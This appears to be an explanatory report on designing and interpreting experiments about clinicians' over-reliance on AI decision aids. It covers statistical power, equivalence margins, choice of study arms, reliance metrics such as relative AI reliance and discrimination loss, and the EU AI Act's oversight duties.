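Published studies often judge sample size by the number of readings or cases. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compared its required sample size with 360 readings, which came from nine readers and 20 cases. Everett and colleagues also calculated power by case. If cases from the same clinician had a correlation of 0.2, their 254 cases from 70 clinicians would provide about as much information as 167 independent cases. Their analysis allowed for differences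 between clinicians, but they assigned whole sessions of up to five people to one workflow, which can also make results within a session more alike.

Showing every doctor both labels makes the experiment's purpose easier to guess but requires far fewer doctors. If each doctor saw eight wrong recommendations, four under each label, the experiment would need about 77 doctors in total to detect the 10-point difference, compared with about 231 if each doctor saw only one label.

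### When researchers can claim "no difference"

To claim that two labels have the same effect, researchers must decide beforehand on an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. They can then claim equivalence at the usual 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

The margin should depend on how much harm a wrong decision would cause. If a tool is wrong for 50 of every 1,000 patients, a 5-percentage-point rise in following wrong advice means 2.5 more wrong decisions per 1,000 patients. That increase may be tolerable for a skin rash but not for a stroke.

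If doctors follow 40% of wrong advice under both labels, a study needs about 1,645 independent judgements per arm for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 percentage points. If each doctor receives four wrong recommendations and the correlation between the same doctor's judgements is 0.2, that is about 658 doctors per label. A 10-point margin would need only about 411 independent judgements per arm, but it would allow a label effect that most hospitals would want to know about. The 2021 intervals from Gaube and colleagues reached 12 points or more, so they would not fit within even the 10-point margin.

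The interval in the trial by Everett and colleagues, −1.7 to 7.6 points, fits within a 10-point margin but not a 5-point one, so anyone who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can decide whether to claim equivalence. Yan avoids this mistake by stating that the experiment was not designed to test equivalence. With correct advice, the odds ratio for answering first was 0.82 (0.60 to 1.13), so answering first might have kept those participants from using a good deal of useful advice, or it might have had no effect.

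### The smallest set of arms for each question

Every extra arm needs its own doctors, so it makes sense to run only the arms needed to answer the question. Arms that concern over-reliance should include both right and wrong advice.

| Research question | Smallest set of arms |
|---|---|
| Does the AI's advice change decisions? | No advice; AI advice |
| Do doctors respond differently because the advice is an AI's and not a person's? | Same advice under an AI label; under a human label |
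| Does "AI" matter beyond the fact that a tool gave the advice? | Same advice under an AI label; under a conventional tool's label |
| How much of the total effect comes from the advice, and how much from the label? | No advice; same advice under a human label; under an AI label |
| Do an AI's own errors mislead doctors more than a colleague's? | Real AI advice and real human advice, both with the source hidden |
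| Does the label's effect depend on who really wrote the advice? | AI-written and human-written advice, each under both labels |
| Does answering first protect doctors more against an AI than against a colleague? | Same advice under each label, shown before or after a first answer |
| Which source should a hospital use? | The real AI and the real alternative, each as the hospital would use it |

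## Whether judging over-reliance requires a human comparison

"Doctors over-rely on AI" can mean two things. The comparative claim is that doctors follow wrong AI advice more than they would follow the same advice from another source, such as a radiologist or a risk score. Label experiments test this claim. The absolute claim is that doctors follow AI advice more than its accuracy warrants. Testing that requires a standard for how often a sensible doctor would follow the particular aid, but it doesn't require a human-label arm.

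The absolute and comparative claims can each be true without the other. If doctors treat a mediocre AI exactly as they treat an excellent radiologist, they may over-rely on the AI only in the absolute sense. If they follow an excellent AI a little more readily than a radiologist, but still less than its record deserves, only the comparative claim is true. A count of accepted errors, like the one from the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, doesn't establish either claim.

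### A standard that doesn't depend on hindsight

Under the simplest standard, a doctor should accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and object that nobody can apply it until the outcome is known. It can also judge identical decisions differently. They imagine two loan applications with the same details, for which the AI makes the same prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the AI counts as appropriate for the first loan but not the second, although the lender could not have told the two apart.

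In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode 40.0% of wrong AI advice when it came without explanations and 37.7% when it came with them. These percentages don't show how many of the errors a careful person could have caught.

Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means a person follows the AI when, given what she knows at the time, she can expect it to do better than she would. If she is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 99.999% of the time, she should follow it when unsure, even though it will occasionally be wrong.

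The same reasoning holds for less extreme figures. Suppose a doctor has to say whether each of 1,000 films shows pneumonia. Her decision aid is right in 90% of cases and she is right in 75%, but she can't tell which cases are which. If their errors are unrelated, the films divide like this:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 675 | 225 |
| Aid wrong | 75 | 25 |

She has a choice to make only in the 300 cases where she and the aid disagree. Let f be the share of those cases in which she follows the aid. Since she has no idea who is right, she picks them at random:

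Correct decisions = 750 + 225f − 75f = 750 + 150f

Any increase in f helps, so she should always follow the aid. She then makes 900 correct decisions instead of 750, but adopts all 100 of the aid's errors, including 75 that she would have avoided on her own. A study that examined only wrong advice would find that she followed it every time. If she instead overrode the aid in half of their disagreements, she would adopt fewer of its errors but make 75 more wrong decisions overall.

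Steyvers and Kumar point out that when always following the AI is the best policy, it is unclear why a person should be involved, except for legal and ethical reasons.

### How a warning sign changes the best policy

Now suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients were lying down when the film was taken. The doctor can see this and knows that the aid does badly on such films. These numbers are also invented.

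| | Patient upright | Patient lying down |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 900 | 100 |
| Aid right | 850 | 50 |
| Doctor right | 670 | 80 |
| They disagree and the aid is right | 210 | 15 |
| They disagree and the doctor is right | 30 | 45 |

The aid is still right in 90% of cases overall and the doctor in 75%, but always following the aid is no longer the best policy. If she follows it on upright films and uses her own judgement on films of patients lying down, she makes 850 + 80 = 930 correct decisions. Following the aid on films of patients lying down is now over-reliance in the absolute sense, because she has a good reason not to. Under the best policy, she still adopts 30 errors on upright films that she would have avoided alone, because she has no way of knowing which they are.

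Warning signs can take many forms. Fok and Weld mention photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow, and a user who accepts an AI's positive findings and scrutinises only the negative ones, knowing that it rarely raises false alarms. The doctor's own confidence can also be a sign. Steyvers and Kumar describe experiments in which people relied on an AI according to their own confidence, its stated confidence and its overall performance, and came close to the best strategy.

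The sign can be useful without proving that the aid is wrong. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that information can improve decisions by being correlated with the truth, and so disputes Fok and Weld's claim that an AI's explanation does so only if it lets the person verify the answer. The doctor can use the patient's position to judge whose answer is more likely to be right, even though she can't use it to determine whether the patient has pneumonia.

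These examples treat all errors as equally bad. If missing a case of pneumonia is ten times as bad as giving needless antibiotics, she should treat whenever the chance of pneumonia is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. She might then be right to act on almost every "pneumonia" finding, even from a tool that raises many false alarms.

### Measuring reliance with two rates

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure reliance by having people answer, see the advice and answer again. They leave out cases in which the first answer already matched the advice, since these can't show whether the person relied on it. They then calculate two rates:

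Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right

Relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong

A perfect score would be 1 on both, but Schemmer and colleagues expect this to remain a theoretical goal because nobody can detect random errors. In the example without a warning sign, the two rates are f and 1 − f, so the doctor can raise one only by lowering the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off, in which explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance.

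The rates are most informative together. Schemmer and colleagues asked about 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews, with AI advice that was wrong for half of the 16 reviews. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. Participants therefore switched to wrong advice (28.1% of the time) almost as often as to right advice (29.6%), so they seem to have been reluctant to switch at all. The researchers instead took the 71.9% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. When the AI highlighted the words behind its prediction, participants switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, which suggests that they had begun to distinguish right advice from wrong.

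The rates don't show how much reliance would have been correct. The AI was 86% accurate in general but only 50% accurate on the reviews chosen for the experiment, while participants were about 55% accurate without help. Their reluctance to rely on the AI therefore did little harm, but it would have been serious under-reliance if the AI had been as accurate as usual.

Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as any pair of rates at which the person and the AI together outperform either alone. That seems too strict, because without a warning sign, the doctor in the example can't beat the aid's 90%, so even her best policy would not qualify.

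These measures are mostly untested on professionals. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found 22 studies with behavioural measures of appropriate reliance, and 20 of those studies used novices. They also found no agreement on which measures to use.

### Following too often, or following in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, provide the missing standard for judging over-reliance. They define a person's reliance level as the share of her disagreements with the AI in which she follows it. They compare this with the level of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. A person over-relies if her level is higher than the ideal one and under-relies if it is lower.

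In the example with the warning sign, the ideal doctor follows the aid in 240 of 300 disagreements, so the appropriate level of reliance is 80%. Without the sign, the appropriate level is 100%, so over-reliance in this sense is impossible.

A doctor can also follow the aid at the right rate but in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate the two problems using four scores:

- R is the ideal doctor's score, 930 in the example.
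- R₀ is the better of always following the aid and never following it, here 900.
- B is the actual doctor's score.
- Rₘ is the best score possible for someone who follows the aid exactly as often as the actual doctor does.

Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

| Doctor's policy | Reliance level | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
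|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 100% | 100% | 0% | 900 | 100% | 0% |
| Follows 80% of the time, at random | 80% | 80% | 20% | 870 | 0% | 200% |
| Follows unless the patient is lying down | 80% | 93% | 60% | 930 | 0% | 0% |

The doctor who follows the aid at random has exactly the appropriate reliance level, yet she makes 30 fewer correct decisions than the doctor who always follows it. Telling her to trust the aid less would make her decisions worse. To improve, she needs to learn which films the aid gets wrong.

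Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations caused over-reliance. In the reanalysis, participants did follow the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Following the AI on the wrong questions lowered it far more.

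This result depends on how much the ideal decision-maker is assumed to know. The main calculation treats the observed outcomes as the true probabilities, so when every question is different, the ideal decision-maker effectively knows the answers. That could exaggerate discrimination loss, though Guo and colleagues say a more cautious calculation supported the same conclusions. The method also assumes a choice between two answers, so it doesn't suit decisions about doses.

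The calculation requires doctors' own answers without the AI, so the absolute claim needs its own comparison, either a no-advice arm or a first answer from each doctor before seeing the AI's advice.

### One hiring experiment judged by both standards

Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, ran an experiment outside medicine that allows both kinds of judgement. They asked 370 students to act as recruiters and decide whether each of 16 applicants was suitable, with at most 45 seconds per CV. Some students saw advice from "AI-Hire", some from a colleague called Julia Schmid, and some saw none. The advice was right 75% of the time.

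| | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No advice | 68.2% |
| Advice labeled as human | 70.4% |
| Advice labeled as AI | 67.4% |
| Right advice, both labels | 72.7% |
| Wrong advice, both labels | 57.6% |

Students followed wrong advice about 42% of the time, which Cecil and colleagues call over-reliance. Without advice, students were wrong 32% of the time, so wrong advice raised their error rate by about 11 percentage points.

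The results give little support to the comparative claim. Students did slightly better when the advice was labeled as human, but the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for attitudes and experience. The researchers also found no sign that the label changed how students handled wrong advice.

The absolute claim looks doubtful too. A student who followed every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time, better than any group managed. The students lost more by rejecting right advice than they would have lost by accepting all the wrong advice. They could have done better still by checking each CV against the list of criteria. But those who followed wrong advice rated it about as highly as right advice, so they apparently hadn't noticed a problem. Scores were similar when the researchers repeated the experiment with human resources workers.

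### Objections to requiring a human arm

Needless antibiotics harm a patient equally whether the bad advice came from an AI or a radiologist, so a hospital that only wants to know whether its AI does net harm does not need a human comparison arm. The source of the advice matters more when the hospital chooses a remedy. At the invented Hospital B, a training course that removed every special belief doctors hold about AI would reduce wrong decisions after bad AI advice from 54% to 30%. The same course would reduce them only to 50% at Hospital A, which would do better to change when doctors see advice, whether from an AI or a person.

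Researchers could also test the training course without a human arm, by comparing trained and untrained doctors who use the same AI. The human arm mainly helps researchers decide which remedy to test first and whether advice from colleagues needs the same remedy.

Another objection is that doctors may also follow human advice too readily. In the 2021 X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, for instance, wrong advice misled many physicians whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. Equal results under both labels are evidence against the claim that doctors over-rely on AI more than on people, but they don't show that the AI is safe. Suppose doctors accept half of all wrong advice, whatever its source. If a radiologist is wrong about 20 patients in 1,000 and an AI about 100, doctors will accept 10 errors from the radiologist and 50 from the AI. A human arm lets researchers compare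 how doctors respond to each source, but they still have to judge whether those responses are appropriate.

Equal reliance per case can also lead to unequal harm because an AI gives advice far more often than a colleague does. In a hypothetical hospital, doctors read 10,000 films a year and ask a colleague about 500 of them, while the AI comments on every film unasked. If both sources are wrong 10% of the time and doctors accept half of the errors, they accept 25 from colleagues and 500 from the AI. The AI also gives correct advice on 9,000 films, so the larger number of errors is not by itself a reason to remove it. A label experiment can't reveal this difference in accepted errors because it shows doctors the same number of recommendations from each source.

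An AI may also repeat the same error across many hospitals. This alone doesn't raise the expected number of errors, since a hundred hospitals using one AI should see about as many as a hundred using different AIs of equal accuracy. But it concentrates the errors on one kind of patient, and someone who seeks a second opinion at another hospital may get the same wrong answer. The manufacturer can correct the error everywhere at once, though.

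People may also keep making an AI's repeated errors after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), 169 psychology students diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of coloured cells, some with help from an AI. The AI was right on 50 of the 60 pictures but wrong on all ten of one type. Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of those ten, compared with 0.69 for students without it. In a later experiment, participants who had used the AI kept making its errors when they worked without it. Neither experiment had a human adviser, so we don't know whether people would adopt a person's repeated errors in the same way.

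The last objection is that adding a human-label arm reduces statistical power. Suppose researchers can recruit 300 doctors and give each of them four wrong recommendations. With two arms, AI advice and no advice, they could detect a difference of about 10 percentage points, assuming the same correlation between one doctor's decisions as before. A human-label arm would leave 100 doctors per arm and raise the smallest detectable difference to about 12 points. This would weaken the main comparison, and the study might still miss the effect of the label, which is probably smaller than 12 points. Cecil and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 60 participants per condition. With 60 people per label and four wrong recommendations each, the smallest detectable difference in how often people follow wrong advice would be about 16 points.

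A human arm is therefore most useful when researchers want to make a claim about AI as such and can recruit enough doctors to test it. Otherwise, they can make a narrower claim without one, such as "doctors followed wrong advice from this tool".

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. *Automation bias in the AI Act* says the law describes automation bias as a human tendency to over-rely on AI outputs and requires providers to enable awareness of it. The article argues that this focus on providers neglects system design and the context of use as causes of the bias.

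The duty does not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, probably including most clinical decision aids that count as medical devices.

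A duty to enable awareness doesn't involve a comparison with a human adviser or a conventional tool, and it doesn't set a standard for correct use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. The lack of a standard could matter in practice, because a general warning about over-reliance can do harm. If such a warning led the doctor with no warning sign to override her aid in a random tenth of their disagreements, she would make 15 more wrong decisions per 1,000 patients.

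CONSORT-AI, a checklist for randomised trials of AI, covers what a published paper should disclose, so following it can't make up for a missing comparison arm. For readers to judge a claim of over-reliance, a paper should at least report the aid's accuracy on the study's cases and in ordinary use, the doctors' accuracy without the aid, and the exact words the researchers used to describe the aid's source.
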